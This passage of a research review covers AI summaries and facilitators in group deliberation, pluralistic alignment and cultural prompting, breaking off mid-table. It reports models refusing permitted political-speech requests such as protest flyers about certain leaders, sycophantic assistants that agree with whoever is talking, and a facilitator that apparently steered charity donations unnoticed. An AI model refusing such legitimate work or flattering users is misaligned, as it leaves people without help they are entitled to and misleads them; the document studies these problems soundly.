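The earlier finding that models' summaries represent minority opinions less well comes from a dataset called DeliberationBank. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. Five models summarised batches of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions and then rated a summary, partly on how well it represented what they had written.

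Comparing 18 models required far more ratings than people could supply, so the researchers trained a small model to predict how people would rate the summaries. Given an opinion and a summary, it estimates how well the summary represents the opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its predictions correlated only moderately with people's ratings (about 0.48), but the best general-purpose model the researchers tried as a judge reached about 0.20.

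To test for bias against minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions. One asked for a position on tariffs, and the other was an open question about how AI changes people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways:

- **Self-declared:** people who thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans.
- **Statistical:** the tenth of opinions that least resembled others on the same side or theme, judged by their embeddings.

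The table shows how far the minority's average score was below everyone else's.

| Minority | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-declared | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Statistical | 0.03 | 0.04 |

When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the small size of a minority does not explain the gaps. One point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 in these scores, so the largest gap is about two-thirds of a point. That is slightly more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst of the 18 models (0.622 and 0.550). All the models scored lower for self-declared minorities, so switching to a higher-scoring model would probably not solve the problem.

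Of all the opinions that were rare or whose holders felt in the minority, fewer than 10% met both conditions. One person who was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data felt unusual, although many others had written much the same. Another used AI for help with brewing kombucha, which was rare, but did not feel in the minority. A government that checks its summaries only for rare arguments could therefore miss people who feel alone in their views.

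The comparison included no human summaries, so these gaps do not show that officials would do better without AI. Any summary of 1,000 opinions must leave some out, and few people would object if it omitted the mention of kombucha. The small model may also give hesitant opinions low scores because they contain little for a summary to match. The tariff result is the most worrying, because a summary has room to report both sides of a question with two main positions.

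One possible remedy is to combine the opinions in a separate step before writing the summary. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, using reviews by film critics. The critics openly disagreed about at least one aspect of roughly 40% of the films. The system recorded each critic's verdict on aspects such as plot and pacing, calculated the combined verdict closest overall to the individual ones, and then had a model put it into words. Some models, including GPT-5, handled disagreement without the extra step, but adding it made results more consistent across models.

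More consistent summaries are not necessarily fairer to minorities. If the calculation simply adds up the departures, seven critics who liked the plot outweigh three who hated it, and the model that writes the summary may receive no information about the disagreement.

Another option is to publish a few of the participants' own statements. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) compared ways to choose them, using data from a platform where people vote on one another's statements. They warn that a search for consensus can erase minority voices. One alternative protects every group that makes up at least 1/k of the participants, where k is the number of statements chosen. If all the group's members approve of the same statement, at least one member must approve of a statement in the selection. With 100 participants and five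 statements, this guarantee covers groups of 20 or more, but not a community of 12.

### Group statements from the Habermas Machine

A summary for officials only has to describe disagreement, while a joint statement has to be one that the group can accept. Tessler and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system for writing such statements and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* lists the steps:

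1. Each member writes an opinion.
2. The AI writes several statements for the whole group.
3. The members rank the statements.
4. They write critiques of the winning statement.
5. The AI uses the critiques to write revised versions.
6. The members rank these as well.

The critiques give dissenters a second chance to be heard. Someone whose objection is missing from the first winning statement can point this out, and the AI then has to address a specific complaint about that text.

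Tessler and colleagues report that, in experiments with 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided after using the system, but not after only reading one another's opinions. However, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the AI's statements did not differ significantly from the human mediators' in how far they included the minority position. Participants' preference for the AI's statements is therefore not evidence that those statements served minorities better.

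The system gives minorities more opportunity to express their views than influence over the final statement. Tessler and colleagues designed it to maximise the group's approval ratings, and members choose the final statement by ranking the drafts. A dissenter can get a sentence into a draft, but the sentence survives only if enough of the others rank that draft highly. A fall in disagreement is also hard to interpret without knowing whose views changed, because it could mean that both sides compromised or that the minority gave in.

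### AI facilitators in live discussions

A facilitator joins the conversation while people are still making up their minds, so it can affect the result more directly. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people divided $7,200 in real donations among charities. In each of three rounds, a group of three discussed three charities in a five-minute text chat, and each member then proposed a split. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final payout.

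The larger of the two studies, with 675 participants, compared unaided discussions with ones led by Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some rounds the model summarised the discussion, and in others it asked questions when it detected problems such as hasty agreement. Neither approach significantly increased agreement, perhaps because groups already agreed closely without help.

The facilitator did affect where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget on average when Gemini asked questions, and 3.8 points less when it summarised. Models usually give egalitarian answers in surveys, which would suggest a shift in the other direction, so Gemini's values don't obviously explain the result. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that Gemini gave unusual proposals more weight by repeating them. Such repetition might even strengthen a minority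 view, but only by accident and without the group knowing.

This evidence of steering is weaker than it may seem. The researchers had planned to measure agreement, and their analysis of individual charities was exploratory. The p-values may also be too small if the test treated three people as independent when they had just negotiated with one another.

Participants preferred having an AI facilitator, and 196 of them gave inclusion as a reason in their comments. But messages were no more evenly distributed among group members. The average variance within a group was 2.22 without AI, 2.39 with summaries and 2.14 with questions. People also wrote slightly less with Gemini, averaging 14 messages per round instead of 15. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". That may be too harsh, because message counts don't measure whether others took a quiet member's point more seriously.

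A larger experiment found that AI can draw out quiet members. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, randomly assigned 1,475 Americans to 281 groups. Five members of each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member saw only some of the facts, and these made Myloria look best. All the facts together favoured Eldoron, so a group could find the better choice only if its members shared what they knew.

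| Help given to the group | Every member added a new fact | Group chose Eldoron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39% | 31% |
| One written reminder to share information | 44% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o as facilitator | 61% | 23% |

GPT-4o may have done better at this than the human facilitators because it addressed people directly in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the humans. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, however, and a professional might have matched GPT-4o. GPT-4o mainly helped by getting otherwise silent members to contribute something. The most active members shared no more facts than before.

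The extra information did not improve the decisions by a statistically significant amount (last column). If the AI-led groups had simply counted the pros and cons raised in their own chats, 63% would have chosen Eldoron, but only 23% did. Their choices depended more on what members said about Myloria, the initial favourite, than on what they said about Eldoron. The AI had helped quiet members contribute more, but the others gave too little weight to what they said.

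A later experiment, reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), had a better result. It asked 138 groups of three to choose among three job candidates, again with information split among the members. GPT-5 read the chat and posted a summary, a nudge to a quiet member or a counterargument when it predicted that doing so would help. It was not told which candidate was best. Without GPT-5, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose the best candidate. When GPT-5 wrote to the whole group, 26 of 46 did (56.5%), as did 26 of 46 when it wrote to each member privately.

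Several differences might explain why this facilitator improved decisions when GPT-4o did not. GPT-5 is a newer model, and it argued against early agreement as well as encouraging people to speak. The task was also easier in one respect, because the members did not all start out favouring the same wrong option.

A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, and the odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with AI. Some of the improvement may therefore come from persuading a last holdout in groups where the majority was already right. That is useful when there is a right answer, but the same pressure could be harmful when the holdout has a religious or moral objection.

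As in the charity experiment, AI did not make participation more equal, as measured by the number of words each person wrote. Groups with a shared facilitator did reveal more of the private information about the best candidate, an average of 2.3 items instead of 1.7. Córdova and colleagues say it is not yet known whether such a facilitator would help with decisions that have no correct answer.

### One junior and three seniors

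People may also keep quiet because they could be penalized for disagreeing. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created this situation with 96 Koreans in 24 groups. They randomly made three members of each group "seniors" and one a "junior". The instructions steered seniors toward a safe choice and the junior toward a bold one, and the juniors believed that part of their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation.

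Each group made one decision without AI and one with GPT-4o, which took part in one of two ways:

- **Counterarguments:** After every eight messages, the AI questioned the majority's view.
- **Relayed messages:** The AI also accepted private messages from the junior, paraphrased them and posted them as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel.

The table shows the juniors' average results. The first three rows are ratings from 1 to 7.

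| | No AI | Counterarguments | Relayed messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Feeling safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Counterarguments made juniors feel less marginalised, partly because they were no longer the only ones who disagreed. Relayed messages made juniors feel more marginalised, although they wrote more. Seniors discounted the AI's posts, and one explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." One junior had hoped the AI would get an idea taken seriously, but the group dismissed it. Another complained that the AI had phrased an idea "too formally", a problem that also appeared in the experiments on writing assistants.

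Lee and Lee (2026) conclude in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* that anonymity made the juniors invisible, because it hid who had spoken and led the others to take the message less seriously. They add that neither system was enough to change the outcomes. Groups followed the seniors' preference in about 80% of cases, so even the juniors who felt better gained little influence.

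Only 12 juniors tried each system, so the averages could easily have been different with other people. An earlier paper, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, also found that counterarguments raised satisfaction, but it is probably not independent confirmation. It seems to report half of the same experiment, because the juniors in its 12 groups had the same average and standard deviation for psychological safety with AI (4.08 and 2.15).

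If so, the earlier paper also explains why the table shows juniors feeling slightly less safe with counterarguments than without AI. The "No AI" column averages both halves of the experiment. The juniors who received counterarguments started at 3.67 and rose to 4.08, a change that was not statistically significant. The others must have started at about 4.83, so relayed messages reduced their sense of safety by more than the table shows.

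### When the minority is cultural

How well these results apply to a cultural minority depends on how much it resembles the minorities in the experiments. For summaries, applying them mainly assumes that a model treats an argument from an unfamiliar culture like other rare arguments. Cultural minorities could be represented worse if they write cautiously in a second language and their objections sound like uncertainty, or better if members of one community send in many similar replies, which are easier for a model to detect than a single odd one.

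The experiments on facilitators also hid many of the differences that would matter in a mixed group. Parisi and colleagues gave participants animal names, and Alsobay and colleagues gave them colours. Neither the AI nor the other members could easily react to someone's name, accent or religion. In a real meeting they could, and models have shown prejudice against speakers of African American English based on dialect alone.

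A further assumption is that cultural disagreements, like gaps in knowledge, can be resolved by sharing information. Colleagues who learn that a job candidate has an exceptional publication record can add it to the list of strengths, but people who hear that a colleague's religion requires a dinner without alcohol may understand and still disagree. An AI that brings out more facts might help if they did not know about the religious rule, but not if they knew and did not care.

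Encouragement to speak may also be less welcome in some groups. GPT-4o wrote messages such as "Red, we haven't heard from you", which could embarrass someone who has learned to let senior colleagues speak first. The facilitator's cultural default could also affect what it chooses to repeat and what it questions. None of these experiments tested either possibility.

The Korean result applies most directly to people who are outnumbered and have something to lose. That might describe a recent immigrant on probation, but not a Nigerian director who manages a mostly British team. All the participants were Korean, so the experiment cannot show what happens when members disagree about how much deference seniority deserves. Relayed messages may fail more widely, since the seniors ignored them because they came from an AI, not because of the junior's rank.

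### Groups with non-native speakers

Some experiments have used groups of people with different native languages, which are closer to culturally mixed groups. *AI-Based Speaking Assistant* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied 31 teams of two native English speakers and one native Chinese speaker. The native English speakers had grown up in English-speaking countries, while the Chinese speakers had lived in one for less than a year. Each team had two discussions of up to ten minutes, one about which items would be most useful for surviving in a desert and one about which would be most useful for surviving at sea.

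In one of the two tasks, the Chinese speaker had a private assistant based on GPT-4. They could type a few words in Chinese, English or both, and the assistant suggested something to say based on those words and the conversation so far. For example, "torch" and the Chinese for "calling for help at night" produced a full English sentence about using the torch as a signal.

The table shows the Chinese speakers' average ratings of their own experience, on scales from 1 to 7.

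| | Without AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speaking competence | 3.23 | 3.36 |
| Anxiety | 3.62 | 3.71 |
| Workload | 3.31 | 3.44 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The effort of typing may have cancelled out the benefits, since 20 of the 31 Chinese speakers found it difficult to type during a conversation. Nearly half of their requests were for help justifying a choice, and these took an average of 87 seconds to type in a ten-minute discussion. The competence scale covered only grammar, tense and vocabulary, so it could have missed an improvement in people's arguments.

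In interviews, 13 participants said that the assistant turned their scattered ideas into organised speech. One saw the native speakers nod and accept an argument based on the assistant's suggestions, which is a small sign of influence. However, Qin and colleagues did not measure whether a team's final ranking moved closer to the Chinese speaker's own.

The assistant could also replace a person's view instead of expressing it. In 12 of the 76 requests, participants typed only a keyword such as "rope", and the assistant supplied the argument. Another participant worried that after reading a suggestion aloud, "what I say is not what I think". In a discussion about family or religion, an assistant with a Western default might supply an argument that is familiar to the native speakers but that the person using it does not believe. The group would then learn less about what its minority member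 thinks, even though that person spoke more.

Other tools are meant to change how the whole group behaves. Qin and colleagues describe an agent by Li and colleagues that gives a non-native speaker a turn after native speakers have taken several in a row, or when the non-native speaker asks for one. Another tool, by Duan and colleagues, warns native speakers when they talk too fast or use complex language, which makes the majority partly responsible for being understood.

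*Alleviating Linguistic and Interactional Anxiety of Non-Native Speakers in Multilingual Communication* (2026) tested a newer tool that helps both the speaker and the listener. 25 pairs of native and non-native speakers used it while working on tasks together. It offered translation and speaking support, along with a channel to help the two better understand each other's situation. Non-native speakers felt more confident about speaking, less anxious about the interaction and less burdened, especially if their English was below average for the group.

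The better result may come from the tool's design or from the setting, since it is easier to get a turn to speak with one native speaker than with two. If the design made the difference, assistants might help minority members more by explaining those members' difficulties to the majority than by giving them better sentences.

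## What fair representation would mean

Moving a model away from one culture's values means moving it toward something else, so anyone who wants to correct the bias needs a target. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, defined three possible targets, which they call kinds of pluralism:

- **Overton pluralism:** The model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer is reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a significant share of the population agrees with it. Developers may also rule some answers out, for example on safety grounds. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable.
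- **Steerable pluralism:** The model answers from a perspective that someone has chosen, such as a culture, a philosophy or a single value.
- **Distributional pluralism:** The model gives each answer as often as people in a particular population do. Many of the closeness scores described earlier measure this.

### A mistake in a meeting

Suppose ten colleagues from several countries share an AI assistant in their work chat. During an online meeting, a senior colleague quotes the wrong sales figure, and a junior colleague asks the assistant whether to correct her in front of everyone. Six of the ten would tell her privately afterwards, and the other four would speak up at once.

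With Overton pluralism, the assistant would explain that a private word spares the senior colleague embarrassment, while a public correction stops the others from using the wrong number. This is useful advice, but the approach fails when the assistant has to act. If it notices the error itself, it must decide whether to post a correction for everyone to see. Presenting both options can also mislead people when one is clearly better. If the wrong figure were a drug dose, a balanced discussion of etiquette could harm a patient. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this risk of false balance and suggest showing how much support each answer has.

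With steerable pluralism, the junior colleague could ask for advice that suits a workplace where people defer to seniority. But someone has to choose the perspective, and here that choice practically determines the answer. If the senior colleague writes the assistant's instructions, she can protect herself from public correction. Naming a culture may also produce a stereotype. Jeripity Venkata suspects that this is why models gave users in Japan more collectivist advice than Japanese survey answers would suggest, although the survey scores in that study are unreliable.

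An assistant may also adopt a perspective that nobody asked for. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that current assistants learn to agree with whoever is talking to them. Such an assistant might tell the junior colleague that speaking up is honest, and later tell the senior one that public corrections are rude. The paper recommends that assistants point out conflicts between values and change position only for good reasons. Its evidence comes from a small test of two models.

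With distributional pluralism, the assistant would recommend a private word 60% of the time and a public correction 40% of the time. Its advice would match the team's views over many conversations, but the junior colleague asks only once, and chance decides which answer they get. This approach also requires choosing which population to match, and the team, the company and the country may all be divided differently. Sorensen and colleagues see this kind of pluralism as useful mainly for simulating a population, such as to test a survey.

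One model cannot always achieve all three kinds of pluralism. If one colleague in five holds a view, Overton pluralism might require the assistant to include it in every answer, while distributional pluralism would have it appear in only a fifth of them.

Researchers have also paid unequal attention to the three. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) reviewed 70 works and found 29 that specified both a kind of pluralism and the people whose views defined success. None of the 29 tested Overton pluralism for a particular country or subgroup, so we know little about whether a model's "reasonable answers" include those that people in Nigeria, for example, would consider reasonable.

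### The argument for matching people's values

A kind of pluralism does not determine whose values should count. One popular answer is that models should match the values of the people they serve. The argument has four premises:

1. A model that gives advice cannot avoid favouring some values.
2. A group's typical answers represent its members.
3. Survey answers show what people value.
4. When a model has to favour some values, they should be those of the people it serves.

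If all four are true, a model that serves a group should match the group's typical survey answers.

### Refusing to choose a default

One objection to the first premise is that an assistant could stay neutral by declining to say what the junior colleague should do. But declining can still favour one side, because without encouragement the junior colleague may say nothing, which is what people who believe in deferring to seniors would prefer.

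*Designing for Disagreement* (Ng, 2026) describes a robot guide in a busy station that can help only one person at a time. One tourist wants directions, and someone else is upset about a lost wallet. Whether the robot goes by urgency or by order of arrival, it applies one idea of fairness over another, and if it doesn't state its rule, nobody can see that there was a choice.

Ng proposes that the station approve a short list of rules and that its staff choose one for each shift, because people in a hurry might pressure one another if every user could set the rule. The robot would state the rule whenever it made someone wait, and that person could challenge the decision. A team could similarly agree in advance on how its assistant handles corrections. Ng has not tested the idea, and senior colleagues might dominate the choice of rule as easily as they dominate the meeting.

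### National averages and dissenters

The second premise leaves out people who disagree with their group. According to *Whose Norms?* (2026), people agreed with one another least about situations set in their own country, perhaps because they knew more about the exceptions. Models could pick the majority's answer and still misjudge how divided people were.

A model can match an average and still be wrong about everyone included in it, as the earlier example about divorce showed. It can even swap the views of two groups. In a case adapted from a hypothetical example by Wu and Bodhwani, a company has two offices of equal size. In one, 80% of people prefer to be corrected in private, and in the other, 20% do. A model that swaps these figures still matches the company average of 50%, but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each office.

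Telling a model to answer as a member of a culture doesn't ensure that it represents that culture fairly. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) found that models given this instruction matched some subgroups more closely than others, and that the favoured subgroups varied between communities. A user who asks for a country's view may therefore get the view of only some of its people, without knowing which people.

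Developers could try to make models match the views of smaller groups, such as religious women over 65. But surveys include few people from each small group, which makes estimates of their views less certain, and a member may still disagree with most of the group.

A better defence of national averages is that they may be less wrong than a foreign default. In *Whose Norms?*, country explained more of the variation in judgements than age or gender did. This is a good reason to use a national average when the model knows only the user's country, but it does not justify overriding what a user has said.

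### Survey answers and considered judgements

Some survey questions measure what people do, not what they think is right. One item in *The American Ghost in the Machine* covers how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss. If most people in a country answer "usually", fear is common there, but people may wish it weren't. A model that treated this answer as a value might advise a junior colleague to stay silent because other people are afraid.

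Critics of matching can make the same mistake. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) list values held by majorities that they think AI should not adopt. As evidence, they report that about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs through personal connections, but many may resent the practice. Their figures on bribery are better evidence, since fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe is never justifiable.

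Sincere approval can also change when people learn more or hear the other side. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes the preferences people reveal through their choices from their ideal preferences, roughly what they would want if they were well informed and thought clearly. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) likewise treats a large dataset of people's choices in moral dilemmas as descriptive, not as a guide to what a system should do.

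Replacing survey answers with considered judgements is risky because someone has to decide what people would think on reflection, and a developer could easily attribute their own opinions to everyone else. It would be safer to ask people what colleagues should do, rather than what colleagues usually do, and to let them discuss the question before they answer. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly favours principles that come from a fair process of public deliberation.

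### Majority values and human rights

The fourth premise is hard to defend when the people a model serves want to treat others badly. Kazeev and Phan cite UNICEF figures showing that about 30% of adults worldwide, and a majority in some countries, think raising a child properly requires physical punishment. A model that matched the majority in those countries would advise parents to hit their children.

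Defenders of matching can reply that it should stop where it would harm others, and Sorensen and colleagues allow for such limits. But setting that limit requires a standard other than matching, and human rights are an obvious candidate.

Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether models less aligned with WEIRD countries give more answers that conflict with human rights. They put questions from the World Values Survey to five models, including BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages. Three models then judged whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three flagged it.

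The first column of figures shows how strongly a model's closeness to a country was associated with that country being Western. The other columns show the share of answers counted as violations.

| Model | Link with "Western" | Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
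| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, gave more culturally varied answers but were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely than GPT-4 to violate human rights under the Universal Declaration. The study measured how close the models were to different countries and reports no separate measure of variety.

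The conclusion depends heavily on the comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was the most WEIRD model overall, yet its violation rate under the Universal Declaration was almost the same as Qwen's, and it had more violations than BLOOM under all three regional charters. GPT-4 may have done better for reasons unrelated to culture, such as more thorough safety training.

The study's method of identifying violations is another weakness. The judges were GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, which were also three of the five models under test. Two of the researchers checked 150 answers by hand. They disagreed on 12% of them, and an expert on the Declaration settled those disagreements. One difficult case was whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is just a preference. The check found that the judges were right 91% of the time. An error rate of 9% is large compared with gaps of 2 to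 4 points, especially if the judges made more mistakes with some models than with others.

Some of the violations were factual claims rather than value judgements. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered that opposition candidates are prevented from running in elections "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. By that standard, a model would violate human rights by truthfully describing a rigged election. Other cases were clearer, as when Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man.

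The study is therefore weak evidence that making models less Western makes them worse on human rights. Some majority values do conflict with human rights, as the figures on physical punishment show, but the conflict needs a better test. Zhou and colleagues suggest using a smaller set of questions with clear legal or ethical relevance.

### Speech restrictions that spread abroad

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) gives developers a reason to be careful about trying to respect local values by following local laws. The Board is independent, though funded by Meta through a trust, and reviews Meta's decisions about content. In March 2026, it asked ten models from six companies about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan,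 Taiwan, Britain and the United States, have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

The models refused to write a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick 14% of the time for the freer places and 34% of the time for the restrictive ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Gemini 3 Pro refused one flyer about the Thai king, citing lèse-majesté, the crime of insulting a monarch.

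The researchers sent their requests in English from Australia, where Thai law does not apply. The Board is concerned that someone planning a protest in Brisbane about events in China could get less help because of restrictions in China. Such a refusal does not match the user's values, and it may not match those of most Chinese or Thai people either.

The pattern varied between models. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about the freer places and 30% of those about the restrictive ones, while Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group. The Board's figures for Gemini 3 Flash are inconsistent, since it reports that the model never refused but also lists a 25% refusal rate for Taiwan. Across all the models, requests about Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate, despite its strong protection of free speech. Local law cannot explain that result, but models may have learned to treat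 subjects connected with China as sensitive.

The Board could not determine the cause, which might be the training text, later tuning, deliberate restrictions or a combination. When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to recommend supporting the freer governments. But they were also more likely to say that there was no good reason to protest against restrictive ones. Of the responses that said there was no good reason to protest, 57% mentioned risk when the government was restrictive, compared with 12% when it was freer. The reasons models give are not reliable explanations of their behaviour. If concern for safety is the cause, it makes more sense for a user who lives under a restrictive government, such as one in Bangkok, than for a user in Brisbane.

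ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a separate study of questions in different languages. ChatGPT said in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, but in Chinese it said this depends on how you define "democracy". The researchers found that American models are vulnerable to foreign controls when they are trained on text that governments have influenced, but found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots. This is a problem for matching, because text from a country may reflect what its government allows people to publish more than what they believe.

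### Universalists, relativists and pluralists

Universalists believe that some standards apply to everyone. The Oversight Board takes this position when it judges models by international human rights law. Kazeev and Phan propose a "floor" of factual accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness, and would let models adapt to local values only if they meet it. They answer the objection that this floor is Western by arguing that it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, since accuracy, for instance, depends on the facts and competence on results.

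That reply leaves the floor too low for Kazeev and Phan, who want the floor to stop AI from endorsing caste segregation. An accurate, competent, honest and lawful assistant could still help a family find a bride of the same caste. Ruling that out requires a principle of equality, but they say that values such as gender roles have no external benchmark of the kind their floor requires.

Relativists believe that moral claims are right or wrong only by the standards of a particular culture or group. In 1947, the anthropologist Melville Herskovits drafted a statement for the American Anthropological Association warning that the planned Universal Declaration of Human Rights might express only Western values. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) makes a similar complaint about AI, arguing that any fixed morality "freezes a contingent moral snapshot as if it were universal". Zhou and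 colleagues point out that African, Asian and Latin American states supported the Declaration and that later regional charters share its core principles. However, most of Africa was still under colonial rule when the United Nations adopted the Declaration.

Relativism helps people avoid mistaking their own habits for universal rules. But it offers little guidance to a team whose members come from several cultures, because the team has no single set of standards to follow.

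Pluralists believe that there are several genuine values and that they can conflict. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that no common scale exists for ranking values such as honesty, loyalty and mercy. On this view, both honesty and respect matter to the junior colleague's decision, and people can weigh them differently without being mistaken. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that an AI system still has to act, so it must weigh the values anyway, choose arbitrarily or ask a person.

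Gabriel looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept on reflection, without settling which values are true. One way to find them is to imagine choosing a rule without knowing your own position, in this case whether you will be the person who made the mistake or the one who noticed it.

Someone has to run any process for choosing an AI's values. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites Kasirzadeh's work on who has the authority to choose values, and in which contexts. It also cites Qiu's finding that democratic methods of setting AI's values face limits like those in Arrow's theorem. Under that theorem, no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of fairness conditions. A team can therefore have good reasons for its procedure without being able to show that it is perfectly fair.

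Universalists and pluralists may give the same advice about ordinary disagreements over bluntness. Kazeev and Phan consider the difference between direct and indirect communication legitimate, so they could accept an assistant that follows the team's practice. The answer is less clear if most of the team objects to the correction because the junior colleague is a woman. Matching the team would mean advising her to keep quiet, and a universalist who believes in equality would reject that advice. Under Sorensen and colleagues' definition, the majority's view could count as "reasonable" because so many people hold it, unless someone had already ruled it out.

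## Correcting the bias with prompts, language and user profiles

Once people have chosen whose values an assistant should reflect, they need a way to make it reflect them. The easiest methods change only the text the model receives. A user can name a culture, write in another language, or let the assistant keep a profile of them. Researchers have tested these methods mostly with survey questions and one user at a time.

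### Naming a country in the prompt

Cultural prompting tells a model to answer as a person from a particular place. Tao and colleagues put a sentence such as "You are an average human being born in Jordan and living in Jordan" before each survey question. They did this for every country and territory in their study and measured whether the answers moved closer to that place's real position on the cultural map.

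| Model | Average distance without the prompt | Average distance with it | Countries where it helped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The last column counts any improvement, however small, so GPT-3 does well on it even though its average distance hardly fell. The later models improved much more.

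For the remaining 19% to 29% of countries, the prompt made no difference or made the match worse. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Some loss for Finland is unsurprising because the model started so close that it had little room to improve. But the distance from Taiwan also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94, even though there was much more room to improve. A user in Taipei who names Taiwan can't easily tell that the answers have moved further from local opinion.

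The wording of a prompt also matters. Wedgwood and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt on newer models. The table shows how much each one reduced the gap between a model's answers and people's, compared with asking the plain question in English. With the plain question, the gaps were 0.31 to 0.37. A negative figure means the gap grew.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
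| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the local language, names no country | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| Says the user is from the country | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| Tells the model to answer as a person from there | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| Asks the model to predict such a person's answer | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

Of the three prompts that named a country, the one where users say where they are from helped least, although it is the one real users are most likely to write. That is not necessarily a failure, since someone who mentions being Kenyan may not want a tailored answer. Asking the model to predict what people from a country would say worked best for three of the four models, but this is a different task from advising someone from that country. Even with the prediction prompt, GPT-5.4's gap shrank by only about a fifth. The gains were mostly on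 subjects such as religion and gender roles, while questions about democracy and trust in institutions remained difficult.

### Optimised prompts and job titles

A developer can also have a program search for a better instruction. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, tried this on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The search worked roughly as follows:

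1. A language model proposes several versions of the instruction.
2. The model under test uses each version to answer the cultural map's ten questions for a set of countries.
3. The program calculates how far the answers are from those countries' real positions and keeps the most successful version.
4. The researchers test that version on countries that the search did not use.

The table compares the best search method with a hand-written prompt, "You are a citizen of", followed by the country's name.

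| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | Optimised prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
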